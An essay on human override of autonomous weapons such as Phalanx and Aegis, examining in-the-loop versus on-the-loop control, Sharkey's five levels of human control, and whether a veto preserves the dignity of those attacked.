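# Human override of autonomous weapons and the preservation of moral judgement

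## What an override is and how it differs from approval

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Navy has had one, an anti-missile gun called Phalanx, since 1980. The people who operate such weapons can usually override them, which means stopping or changing what the machine is doing or about to do. One argument in the ethics of war is that this power keeps human judgement in the decision to kill, and so preserves, to some degree, the dignity of the people attacked. Critics answer that an override means little when the operator is slow, overloaded or poorly informed. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, helped shape this debate with a report in 2013. Much of the disagreement depends on what the operator can do, and on what happens if the operator does nothing.

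### One engagement, second by second

At about 11.30 p.m. on 30 January 2024 the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls part of Yemen, fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea. The American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down, with no reported injuries or damage, according to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the region. A senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) that the missile had come that close and that the ship used its Phalanx. Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. In Lendon's CNN report, *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, a former navy captain estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 miles an hour and was some four seconds from the ship when a two- or three-second burst destroyed it.

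Neither report gives the mode the gun was in. On those estimates, the engagement would have run roughly as follows in automatic mode. The gun's radar detects an object coming in low and fast. The computer evaluates the track, classes it as a threat and selects it as the target. Seven seconds before impact, the missile is about a nautical mile out, and the gun opens fire then or a second later. The burst uses 150 to 225 rounds at the full rate. Four seconds before impact, the missile breaks up a little over a kilometre from the hull, and the computer assesses the kill. Nobody has to press anything for the gun to fire, but throughout the engagement a sailor at a panel in the ship's combat information centre can watch and disengage the gun from the target. The sailor's veto window, the time between when an operator can first see an intended attack and when anyone can last stop it, opens when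 the track appears on the panel and closes when the gun fires.

The same gun has a manual mode, in which the computer identifies the threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires. The human is in the loop because each attack needs human approval. In automatic mode, the gun is a supervised weapon. It attacks by itself while a human on the loop supervises and can override it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, gave the example of setting a warship's defences to fully automatic, turning the ship towards enemy territory and having everybody get off.

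The three phrases suggest a gradual reduction in human involvement, but moving a person from "in the loop" to "on the loop" also reverses the effect of doing nothing. An attack that once needed the person's approval now goes ahead unless they veto it.

If the operator does not act in time, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while one that is subject only to a veto shoots. Which failure is worse depends on what the weapon is aimed at. Both have happened with the Phalanx gun. In 1987 two missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx never fired. Her captain said that the crew had only a few seconds and was still switching the gun from manual to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The delay may not be the only reason, because investigators suspected that the gun was not in full working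 order, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* reported, though the paper's sources knew of no evidence that it could not have fired in automatic mode. In February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar decoys, during a missile alarm. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was already set to engage automatically. It locked on to the chaff and sprayed the Missouri with 20-millimetre fire, as The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* recounts.

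### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, divides these arrangements more finely, into five levels. His *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a paper for delegates to UN talks on autonomous weapons, adapts the levels from research on how people supervise machinery. The right-hand column below is this report's addition and follows from his definitions.

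| Level | Arrangement | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target, then starts the attack | No attack |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve | No attack |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Attack |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Attack |

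Sharkey regards level 1 as the ideal and level 2 as possibly acceptable if the operator has the time and quiet to deliberate. He rejects the rest. He objects to approval at level 3 because operators tend to accept what the computer proposes and stop looking for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias.

He objects to level 4 on psychological and legal grounds. People reason either quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately, and hurry and stress disrupt slow reasoning. An operator with a few seconds to veto an attack has to rely on fast reasoning, which suppresses doubt, builds a coherent story from fragments, favours the suggestion on the screen and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle can look like a hostile fighter until someone takes the time to look around and sees the wolf among his goats. The legal objection is that, because the attack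 goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, level 4 undermines the presumptions that protect civilians under the laws of war. The best known of these is that a person of doubtful status counts as a civilian.

The psychological objection depends on how long the operator has to veto, and it would lose most of its force if the operator had ten minutes and a clear picture of the target. The legal objection would apply however long the operator had. Sharkey defines level 4 as allowing only a short time for a veto, so his scale has no level for a slow veto, and his rejection of level 4 leaves open whether a slow veto could be acceptable.

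In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini keep the five levels but redefine the fourth as one in which the program selects and engages targets under a human who "retains the power to override its choices and abort the attack". This definition drops the time limit and also covers an attack already under way. They would make levels 1 and 2 the rule and would allow level 4 only for purely defensive weapons, such as Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which protect occupied sites and vehicles from incoming shells and rockets.

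The exception is reasonable, though the supervision does little to justify it. Amoroso and Tamburrini grant in a footnote that a sudden or massed attack on such a site may require a response faster than human reaction times. They therefore accept a veto in the setting where an operator is least able to use it. The exception must be tolerable mostly because the target is a shell or a rocket with nobody in it.

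### What the operator stops

"Override" covers several different acts. *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) describes a demonstration that included most of them, at the US Navy's training centre for Aegis, the computer system that connects the radar and weapons of more than eighty American warships. Three of Aegis's four engagement settings require a person to act before each shot. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the system fires by itself at any track that meets conditions the captain approved beforehand.

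In the Auto-Special run, the officer in charge kept his hand on a key that can cut the voltage to every weapon on the ship. He turned the key to green, the computer fired within a few seconds, and he turned the key back to red. In the final run, the crew let the simulated missile launch and then pressed a button that destroyed it in flight.

A veto in the strict sense stops one attack before it happens and leaves the weapon working against other targets, as when a Phalanx operator disengages a single target. An abort after launch gives the operator more time but requires a munition that can receive the command, which a guided missile may be able to do but a 20-millimetre round cannot. Deactivating the whole system is the least selective of these acts and sacrifices the most protection. An operator who doubts one track out of six, and whose only means of override is the key that shuts the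 system down, must give up the defence against the other five to spare that one.

The key also blurs the line between approval and veto. While it was at red, Auto-Special was switched on but nothing could fire until an officer acted, which amounts to approval. Inaction permitted an attack only during the short time the key was at green. Scharre writes that he felt cheated at first because he had expected to see the crew sit back. A weapon's official mode is therefore a poor guide to the control people have over it, since a careful crew can keep a nominally automatic system under something close to approval, and a careless crew could let approval become a habit of pressing the button.

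Operators may also override a machine by forcing an attack that it would have withheld. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter, although it was flying a commercial route and transmitting its identification signal. Scharre argues that a system following well-written automatic rules should not have fired on it. He does not describe a captain overruling a machine that had held back, so the case only illustrates the risk of giving people the power to force an attack. That risk matters for the argument about dignity because both kinds of override put human judgement in the decision, but only the power to force an attack can kill people whom the machine would have left alone.

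### The judgements that the law requires

Three duties in the laws of war require the kind of judgement that an override is supposed to protect. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. The duty of precautions requires an attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including calling off an attack if the facts turn out not to be as expected. A veto is most directly relevant to this last duty. Amoroso and Tamburrini question whether a force that removes human supervision can meet it at all, because battlefields change in ways that programmers did not foresee.

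Many governments and campaigners express the demand for such judgement as "meaningful human control", the contested standard that human control over the use of force must be real and not merely formal. The British organisation Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that states should not use force without human control, citing both legal compliance and ethical concerns.

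The standard's requirements are less settled. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, propose that operators must make informed and conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful, and that designers, testers and trainers must have made the weapon controllable in practice. They also report that some people treat the standard as a way of building and using weapons so that existing law can be obeyed, while others treat it as a further requirement that could make a weapon illegal even if it met every existing rule. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, leave open how far a person can be from an attack, in distance or time, and still control it.

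The importance of an override depends on when humans must exercise control. If they can do so early, when commanders write the rules, then a supervised weapon may be under human control even if nobody could stop it in time. The Dutch government has defended a view of this kind. Welsh (2019) drafted two versions of a treaty protocol, one requiring a human between the selection of a target and the attack, and the other accepting a human in a "wider loop" that includes defining the classes of target. Aegis fits the wider loop well, since officers draft its firing rules months before a deployment and test them on station with the weapons disabled. Amoroso and Tamburrini find the Dutch view unhelpful for targets that appear after launch. They seem right, because a rule written in port cannot take account of a bus that has just turned into the road.

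Horowitz and Scharre also give an example that challenges part of Sharkey's case. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and may rely entirely on sensors and computers, but Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control. If they are right, time pressure alone does not make a decision meaningless. However, the pilot has an advantage over the supervisor of an automatic gun, because no missile leaves the aircraft until the pilot fires it.

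### Why militaries want supervised weapons

Speed is the most obvious reason. In the demonstration that Scharre watched, a manual engagement took well under a minute. Semi-Auto, which computes part of the firing solution, cut that by more than half, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. A sea-skimming missile that appears late on the radar may leave no time for the slower modes.

Approval is evidently possible against some very fast threats, so speed alone does not determine the choice between approval and override. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Aegis centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing in the Gulf for months with no automatic rules active, and that manual control works well against one or two threats. The U.S. Army's *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* reports that crews in Iraq and Afghanistan used a version of Phalanx against rockets and mortar rounds, with a human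 operator certifying the target.

The case becomes stronger in a saturation attack, when the enemy sends more missiles than the defenders can handle one at a time. Galluch put a warship's watch at ten or twelve people, who might be directing fighters, fighting off patrol boats and launching a helicopter while cruise missiles come in from several angles. He wanted people in the loop for as long as possible, and automatic fire once they were overwhelmed. The early Red Sea fighting did not test this much, because American destroyers had mostly been shooting down one or two targets at a time, as Military Times noted in 2024.

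Militaries also worry about lost communications. If an enemy jams the radio link to an uncrewed aircraft or boat, its operator cannot approve an attack, but a weapon that can continue by itself remains useful. However, jamming also prevents the operator from vetoing an attack. A weapon that keeps attacking after the link fails therefore has a human out of the loop, even if its manual labels the mode differently. To keep a human on the loop, its designers must make it hold fire until the link returns.

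## The argument that an override preserves human dignity

Some lawyers and philosophers think that a supervisor's power to call off an attack matters morally even when the supervisor does nothing for the weapon's accuracy. Their claims about killing by machine combine into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Killing a person is compatible with that person's dignity only if someone weighs the person's life before ending it.
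2. A machine cannot weigh a life.
3. A supervisor who can stop a weapon's attack can weigh the life at stake.
4. A supervised weapon therefore preserves some of what full autonomy removes.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the argument requires someone to weigh the target's life, and an override only makes it possible for a supervisor to do so. If the supervisor looks away at the wrong moment, the requirement is not met. A defender of overrides could weaken the requirement and hold that dignity requires only a person with the power to spare the target, or strengthen it and hold that the supervisor must consider every attack, so that letting one go ahead amounts to a decision. The weaker requirement guarantees less to the people attacked, but it is easier to defend.

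### Why a person must weigh the life

The philosopher Peter Asaro gave the demand a legal basis in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that the laws of war implicitly require a human to decide before anyone uses lethal force, and that people may not delegate this decision to an automated process. On this view, a death that no human decided on is an arbitrary deprivation of life, which human rights law forbids. Heyns brought this argument before the UN Human Rights Council in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013).

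Asaro's reasoning depends on the rules of war needing interpretation. A program can apply the rules of chess without interpreting them, but a soldier who sees a civilian helping the enemy has to judge whether the harm is serious enough, whether the civilian causes it directly, and whether the civilian means it to help one side against the other. Amanda Sharkey (2019) illustrates the point with these tests, which come from the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. She is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

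It is unclear whether an override would satisfy Asaro. In Amanda Sharkey's summary, he objects to giving "unsupervised machines or automated processes" the power to start lethal force, which suggests that human supervision might meet his objection. But he also wants the law to include the principle that taking a life requires an informed and considered human judgement. An unused veto is hard to describe as a considered judgement, so his principle probably requires human approval.

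Heyns adds the moral reason that a person must decide to begin killing and take responsibility for each life lost. He thinks this holds for enemy fighters, whom the laws of war allow soldiers to kill, as well as for civilians. He treats this reason as overriding, because if it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide, no amount of technical skill can make up for it.

Heyns draws much of his support from practice outside war. People let machines make line calls in sport but do not let them judge court cases, and legal systems avoid trying people in their absence. His later article, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, compares autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences. Human rights bodies object when a legislature orders judges to sentence everyone in some category to death, because nobody then considers whether the individual prisoner should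 die. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because the law violated the dignity of the people on board. On his reading, legislators who pass such laws decide in advance, about hypothetical cases, that certain people may be killed, and so does anyone who programs a fully autonomous weapon.

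A supervised weapon fits this comparison only in part. Its designers still decide beforehand what kinds of people it attacks, but its supervisor resembles an official with the power to pardon. A pardon can save a prisoner whose case the legislature did not foresee, and that is valuable. But having an official who can pardon prisoners does not mean that anyone has judged that those who are not pardoned ought to die.

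The premise that a machine cannot weigh a life is more about what machines are than how well they perform. Heyns grants that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. He still denies them power over life and death because they lack "morality and mortality". He admits that some soldiers also have no sense of what it means to take a life, but he thinks a machine by its nature can never have one. A weapon could therefore tell soldiers from civilians better than any person and still fail to weigh a life in his sense.

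### Heyns on the power to override

In paragraph 41 of the 2013 report, Heyns warns that the power to override a supervised weapon may be limited in reality, because a robot's decisions often take nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. In such cases he regards the human as out of the loop in fact, and the weapon as fully autonomous however it is labelled.

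In his later article, published in 2017, Heyns is more open to autonomous weapons. He can foresee human control being meaningful even if people only program the weapon and have a chance to override it, as long as the override is "a real power" and events do not move too fast for a human decision. He thinks there is no affront to dignity when control is meaningful. If such a weapon also picks its targets properly, an army may even have a duty to use it.

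Heyns therefore supports the argument from override conditionally. The 2017 passage mentions only speed, but the 2013 point about information is just as important. A supervisor who has ten minutes but knows nothing about the person under attack can stop the weapon without being able to weigh that person's life.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the 2017 article. Heyns wants someone to take the time to "sign off" on the conclusion that force is necessary in the particular case, though he adds that this deliberation can happen anywhere in the chain that leads to an attack and need not precede every shot. A commander who decides to attack a particular outpost tonight, and leaves the individual shots to a supervised weapon, could meet that standard, but a programmer could not, given Heyns's objection to killing on the basis of hypothetical cases. If people only program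 and watch the weapon, all the attention to the actual case has to come from the person watching, which requires far more than a working override switch.

Heyns confines his argument to force against human beings. It therefore applies to supervised weapons that attack soldiers, vehicles or crewed aircraft. It applies to defensive guns such as Phalanx mainly because they may misidentify something with people in it as a missile.

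### What an override keeps and what it loses

The phrase "to some degree" covers gains and losses that fall on different people. Amanda Sharkey describes a distinction between the duties of those who kill and the rights of those who are killed, which comes from a 2018 report for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Those who kill have a duty to do so only on the basis of a considered and informed human judgement, and those who are killed have a right to some possibility of appealing to the humanity of the enemy. An override does much more to protect that right than to fulfil that duty.

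A person facing a fully autonomous weapon has nobody to appeal to. Heyns concedes that people under attack in modern war seldom have a real chance to appeal to anyone, but he argues that war has never completely excluded the hope of doing so, and that it would if machines could lawfully kill. His example is Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety. An override keeps this possibility open because a supervisor with a veto could also choose to spare the people under attack.

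Heyns thinks that the people on whose behalf the weapon kills also have their dignity at stake, because dignity includes making moral choices and answering for them, and a weapon that replaces their judgement takes the choice away. With an override, a supervisor can still refuse on their behalf, even when the order is lawful. An override also keeps an identifiable person close to the killing, though whether that person is accountable for attacks that nobody stopped is a separate dispute.

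When a human has only a veto, the main loss is a deliberate decision about each death. Heyns says that an attack has until now had to pass two thresholds: the law must allow it, and a human must then find it warranted in the particular case. With a veto, every attack passes the second threshold unless somebody intervenes. Supervision from a distance also does not restore the personal risk that soldiers traditionally took in order to kill. Heyns regards that risk as one sign that the emergency was real, though he acknowledges that remotely controlled drones have already weakened this sign.

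The same override will therefore preserve more dignity on some weapons than on others, depending on what the supervisor sees. A supervisor watching live video of a man walking along a road can see a person he might spare, while one who sees a red symbol on a map has the same power to stop the attack but hardly any reason to think of mercy.

### The freedom not to shoot

Many defenders of autonomous weapons think machines will one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept this for the sake of argument but still want a human in or on the loop. Their working definition of meaningful human control is a human operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement, so an override counts.

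They are dissatisfied with the claim that respect requires human deliberation. They find it unclear how the decision of a soldier at the front differs from the decisions of the officers who deploy an autonomous weapon and the programmers who have enabled it to attack only lawful targets. The soldier may be firing at coordinates that a distant command centre has sent. They suggest that the soldier differs from the weapon in being free not to shoot.

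Shany and Shereshevsky take their main illustration from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who collected stories of soldiers who declined to kill an enemy. In one of them, George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, sees a half-dressed man run along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, and a man holding up his trousers did not look like one to him. He did not fire, although the law would have allowed it. Shany and Shereshevsky find a legal basis for their view in the fact that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. An army that used fully autonomous weapons could end up always applying all the force the law allows against every legitimate target.

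Shany and Shereshevsky's argument suits an override better than Asaro's does, because a veto is a power to spare someone. It also avoids a problem for arguments from compassion, which is that soldiers feel anger and cruelty too. Their argument depends on whether someone could have chosen otherwise, for whatever reason, even on a whim.

This last claim goes too far. Suppose designers built a weapon that randomly held its fire in one attack out of a hundred. The outcome of every attack would then be open, and the people targeted could reasonably hope to survive, but it is hard to see how random restraint would respect them. Heyns also complains that autonomous weapons are sometimes unpredictable, so the problem can hardly be only that their outcomes are fixed. It seems to matter that a person can see a reason for mercy and has the power to act on it. If so, the argument depends partly on what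 the supervisor can see and understand, and not just on whether the supervisor has a choice.

Shany and Shereshevsky also treat a human in the loop and a human on the loop alike, although their own argument implies a difference between them. Orwell spared the man by doing nothing, but a supervised gun in his trench would have killed the man unless Orwell stopped it. He would have had to notice the trousers, feel what he felt, and reach a switch while the man was still running. A soldier who holds his fire can also say, as Orwell partly does, that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but a supervisor who stops an accurate machine can't give an officer that excuse.

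The same applies to Shany and Shereshevsky's worry about using as much force as the law allows. An override can reduce the number of attacks, but a supervised weapon still attacks unless a human intervenes, so it still tends towards that outcome. Their case for human discretion supports approval more strongly than a veto, though it gives some support to both.

They accept that their argument could be outweighed if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced the suffering in war, and claim only to have shown that using them requires a stronger justification. They also accept that a weapon that imitated human restraint, and sometimes held fire when the law permitted an attack, would weaken their case, though they see few signs that states plan to build one.

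### Whether dignity is too vague to help

Critics of the dignity argument complain that nobody agrees on what dignity is. Amanda Sharkey finds that the word can mean a worth that every human being has and cannot lose, a standing that humiliation takes away, or the bearing of someone who behaves honourably in adversity. Views of what offends dignity also differ between cultures and change over time, as they did with slavery. In a 2018 blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Sharkey discusses, Pop considered two senses. If dignity is the value of a being that makes its own choices, an autonomous weapon violates it, but so does any force that harms people. If dignity is a high rank that everybody now shares, being killed by a lesser thing, a machine, might violate it, but opponents of these weapons do not make that argument. Pop concluded that without an agreed meaning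 the word should not be used in the debate.

Supporters of an override can answer the objection that "dignity" is vague by making their argument without the word. The weaker version of the argument claims only that it is better for a person to be able to spare the target than for nobody to be able to. People who disagree about dignity can still assess that claim. The vagueness is a bigger problem for the case for a ban, because supporters of a treaty that outlaws a class of weapons on the ground of dignity have to explain why it outlaws those weapons and not others.

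Amanda Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but denies that they are unique in this. Chemical and nuclear weapons cause terrible suffering, and some writers think that all war is contrary to dignity. She concludes that dignity is not the most compelling reason for a ban, and puts more weight on machines' inability to understand what people around them are doing. But she still insists on meaningful human control, and her objection to relying on dignity alone barely weakens the case for an override. The ability to stop a weapon is still valuable even though artillery shells also kill people whom nobody has considered. If anything, those deaths are a reason to want an abort command in other munitions as well.

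The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher raises a more serious difficulty for overrides. According to Amanda Sharkey, he thinks writers on autonomous weapons inflate the idea of dignity by applying it to humanity as a whole, equating it with morality in general, and using it to express disgust. He takes dignity to mean a short list of individual rights, such as the rights to be free from severe humiliation, to have a minimum of free action, and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. He does not accept that death by machine is demeaning in itself. He says autonomous weapons may violate the dignity of civilians because living under the threat of an unpredictable and inscrutable weapon causes intense dread.

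An override does very little to reduce dread. Birnbacher observes that remotely controlled missiles and drones can cause the same fear, and a human operator has to fire those weapons. If having a human approve each attack does not relieve the fear of the people below, having a human who can veto one is unlikely to. So on Birnbacher's account, a ban might protect dignity to some extent, but an override would hardly protect it. Anyone who defends the override on grounds of dignity has to reject his account and hold that it matters whether a person could have spared the target, even if the target never knew.

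There is good reason to reject at least part of it. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) defends autonomous weapons against arguments from dignity and borrows much from Birnbacher, but he thinks Birnbacher was wrong to leave soldiers out. Birnbacher did so because soldiers are active players in war and so must accept being passive ones too. Zając answers that even people who may lawfully be killed have rights about how it happens, such as the right not to be killed by treachery or in ways that cause unnecessary suffering. It is still disputed whether they also have a right not to be killed by machine.

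### Whether only mercy remains

Zając, a philosopher at the University of Warsaw, takes dignity to mean the inherent worth of every human being. He states each argument from dignity as favourably as he can and tries to show that most of them restate a concern other than dignity.

Asaro calls decisions by machines arbitrary. Zając replies that a process which reliably produces the results that the laws of war require must be responding to the considerations behind those laws, and so cannot be arbitrary. If the process does not reliably produce those results, the complaint is that the weapon breaks the law, and dignity adds nothing to it. He gives a similar answer to the worry that a machine which usually behaves better than soldiers might occasionally do something monstrous that they would never do, such as deliberately shooting a toddler. He says existing law should forbid any weapon capable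 of that.

Heyns would resist the first step. He imagines a computer whose legal rulings lawyers could not tell from those of a human judge, and predicts that people would still not accept it as a source of justice. This prediction rests on intuition, and Zając could answer that people may get used to such a computer. Shany and Shereshevsky offer a better answer. The laws of war permit killing but do not require it, so a machine that perfectly sorted lawful targets from unlawful ones would settle only who may be killed. Whether to kill a particular lawful target would remain open, and deliberating about that is different from asking whether the killing is legal.

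The deliberation that remains is about whether to spare someone, which is close to Zając's own conclusion. He thinks the argument from the absence of mercy is the only argument from dignity that is valid and cannot be reduced to something else. But he thinks other considerations easily outweigh it, and that it cannot justify a global ban. He also doubts that arguments from dignity are strong enough to justify milder regulation.

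He seems right about the ban and less clearly right about regulation. A ban gives up every benefit of autonomous weapons, including any civilian lives that their accuracy would save, and it looks hard to defend if all it preserves is a rare act of mercy. A rule that somebody must be able to stop the weapon gives up much less. The weapon keeps its sensors and its accuracy, and the only losses come from keeping a link open, employing supervisors and sometimes holding fire. Mercy could justify the rule even if it doesn't justify the ban, at least where those losses are small.

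Another reason for the rule, independent of the arguments about mercy and dignity, is that a supervisor may catch a mistake and save a civilian's life. This benefit depends on how well people supervise, which is a question for experiments.

### Cruel soldiers and accurate machines

Arguments from dignity can make human killing sound more thoughtful than it is. A frightened soldier may shoot at a shape in a doorway, and a gunner may never see the people he kills. Heyns himself describes human compliance with the laws of war as "appallingly low". The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, argues that anyone who cites soldiers' capacity for compassion as a reason against autonomous weapons must also consider the times when soldiers feel none and kill civilians intentionally. Amanda Sharkey reports that another critic, Saxton, notes that war generally compromises dignity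 when it sacrifices people to military objectives. Saxton opposes a ban, but he too wants enough human control to keep people responsible for what the weapons do.

Heyns replies that soldiers can fall below the legal minimum but can also rise above it, whereas designers would build machines only to meet it. His reply works only if soldiers rise above the minimum often enough to make up for the times they fall below it. Nobody has calculated whether they do, and they may well not.

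The objection is strong against preferring human soldiers to autonomous weapons. It is much weaker against an override, because a supervisor who has only a veto can spare a target out of mercy but cannot add one. An angry soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, while an angry supervisor can at worst decline to stop an attack that the weapon would have made anyway.

But mercy has its own faults. Orwell held his fire because the running man looked like a fellow creature, similar to himself. A supervisor may see a fellow creature more readily in some people than in others, and might stop attacks on men who dress as he does and let the rest go ahead. Heyns borrows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that everyone is entitled to equal concern and respect, and mercy of this kind would not be equal. A veto can also lead to deaths on the supervisor's own side, if the attack would have stopped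 somebody who was about to kill.

The remaining objection is that a weapon that kills fewer civilians may show people more respect than a soldier who kills more of them after due reflection. Heyns ends his article with this objection. He accepts that autonomous weapons might one day save very many lives, but still opposes them if they lack meaningful human control. He points out that human rights law forbids torture even where it might save lives, and limits mass surveillance even though it may prevent attacks. He adds that machines will also make errors, perhaps with nobody to answer for them, so the choice is not simply between civilians' lives and fighters' dignity.

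The comparison with torture assumes too much. Most people who reject torture already believe that it seriously wrongs the victim, but critics such as Birnbacher and Zając dispute whether a lawful attack by a machine wrongs an enemy soldier more than the same attack by a person. The civilians who would die under a ban could also reasonably ask why the manner of a fighter's death should count for more than their lives. If autonomous weapons turned out to be much more accurate than soldiers, this objection would probably defeat the case for an absolute ban, as Shany and Shereshevsky nearly concede.

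It does not defeat the case for an override in the same way, since a supervised weapon can be as accurate as an unsupervised one. Heyns could escape his own dilemma this way, because he has no objection to a weapon that targets well and leaves people a real power to stop it. But to have that power, a supervisor needs time to look at the target and think, and in that time the target may fire or disappear. Designers can avoid the delay by making the veto window so short that it never holds the weapon up, but the supervisor would then be out of the loop in the sense of paragraph 41.

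## Whether an unused veto is a human decision

Most attacks by a supervised weapon go ahead because nobody stops them. Doing nothing is sometimes a judgement, and an override can keep human judgement in these killings only in those cases. A football referee who watches a hard tackle and lets play go on has judged the tackle fair, but one who was looking elsewhere has made no judgement, even though the players hear no whistle in either case.

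### Three operators

Suppose a supervised gun guards a mountain road in a war zone. It picks out a man carrying something long, marks him on an operator's screen, and will fire unless the operator presses a button. In three versions of this case, each with a different operator, the operator does not press the button and the man dies.

The attentive operator has a minute to veto the shot. She zooms in with a camera, sees a rifle and a radio, watches the man settle behind a wall above the road, considers sparing him, and does not press the veto button. The inattentive operator has the same camera but spends the minute writing up the previous shift. The rushed operator also has the camera, but his gun fires half a second after it marks the man. In all three cases, the gun's log contains a target, a chance to veto, and no veto.

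One way to tell the three operators apart is to ask whether each would have acted differently if the facts about the man had been different. If he had been carrying a shovel, the attentive operator would have noticed and pressed the button, while the other two would still have let him die. An omission expresses a judgement about a person when it depends on the facts about that person and on what the operator makes of them, so only the attentive operator made a decision about the man.

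Even she has to decide in time. Suppose she sees the rifle, notices that the man looks about fifteen, and is still making up her mind when the minute runs out. The gun then kills him, although she never decided that it should. If the gun had needed her approval, it wouldn't have fired while she was undecided. Nobody can tell from the log whether she had finished thinking.

The inattentive operator decided only how to use her own time. If she forgot to look at the camera, she did not even adopt a rule about whom the gun could kill. If she ignored the camera because the gun had marked the right targets all week, she in effect adopted a rule that it could kill whomever it marked next. That is close to what Heyns objects to in programmers, who decide in advance about hypothetical people.

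She is still responsible for failing to check. In a paper on lethal autonomous weapons, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) distinguishes prospective responsibility, a duty to do something in the future, from retrospective responsibility for what one has done or failed to do. Someone who neglects a duty to check targets becomes retrospectively responsible for that neglect. The duty makes her omission blameworthy, but the omission is still not a judgement about the man.

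The rushed operator didn't make a decision about the man either. At best he could have hit the button by reflex and spared the man for a reason unrelated to the man himself. He could have switched the gun off at the start of his shift, but that would have been a decision about whether to use the gun, not about the man.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give a more general account of when people control a machine. They point out that someone can be in the loop without being in control, like the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic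 who sees that somebody in the street needs help but cannot go out fails the first requirement, and someone who acts because of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people around it as one such process, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the whole system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system that checks for children near a target should detect them when they are there and give no alarm when they are not, across a wide range of circumstances, and the attack should change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast this with an image classifier that learned to tell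 wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results, but it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A gun that had learned to fire at people holding long, thin objects might similarly work well for months and then fire at a man carrying a shovel.

The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. This person need not be in control at the moment of the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when she hits someone, but her responsibility traces back to her choice to drink when she knew she would be driving.

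On this account the operator is part of the system, so an attentive operator improves its tracking. The gun alone may respond only to the object's shape, but the gun and operator together respond to whether it is a rifle. The attack also traces to her, provided she understands the gun and accepts that she will answer for what it does.

With the inattentive operator, tracking depends entirely on how well the gun sorts people. If it confuses shovels with rifles, tracking fails however good her camera is. The attack still traces to her through her earlier choice to ignore the screen, as the crash traces to the drunk driver. It may also trace to a superior who told her to do her paperwork on duty.

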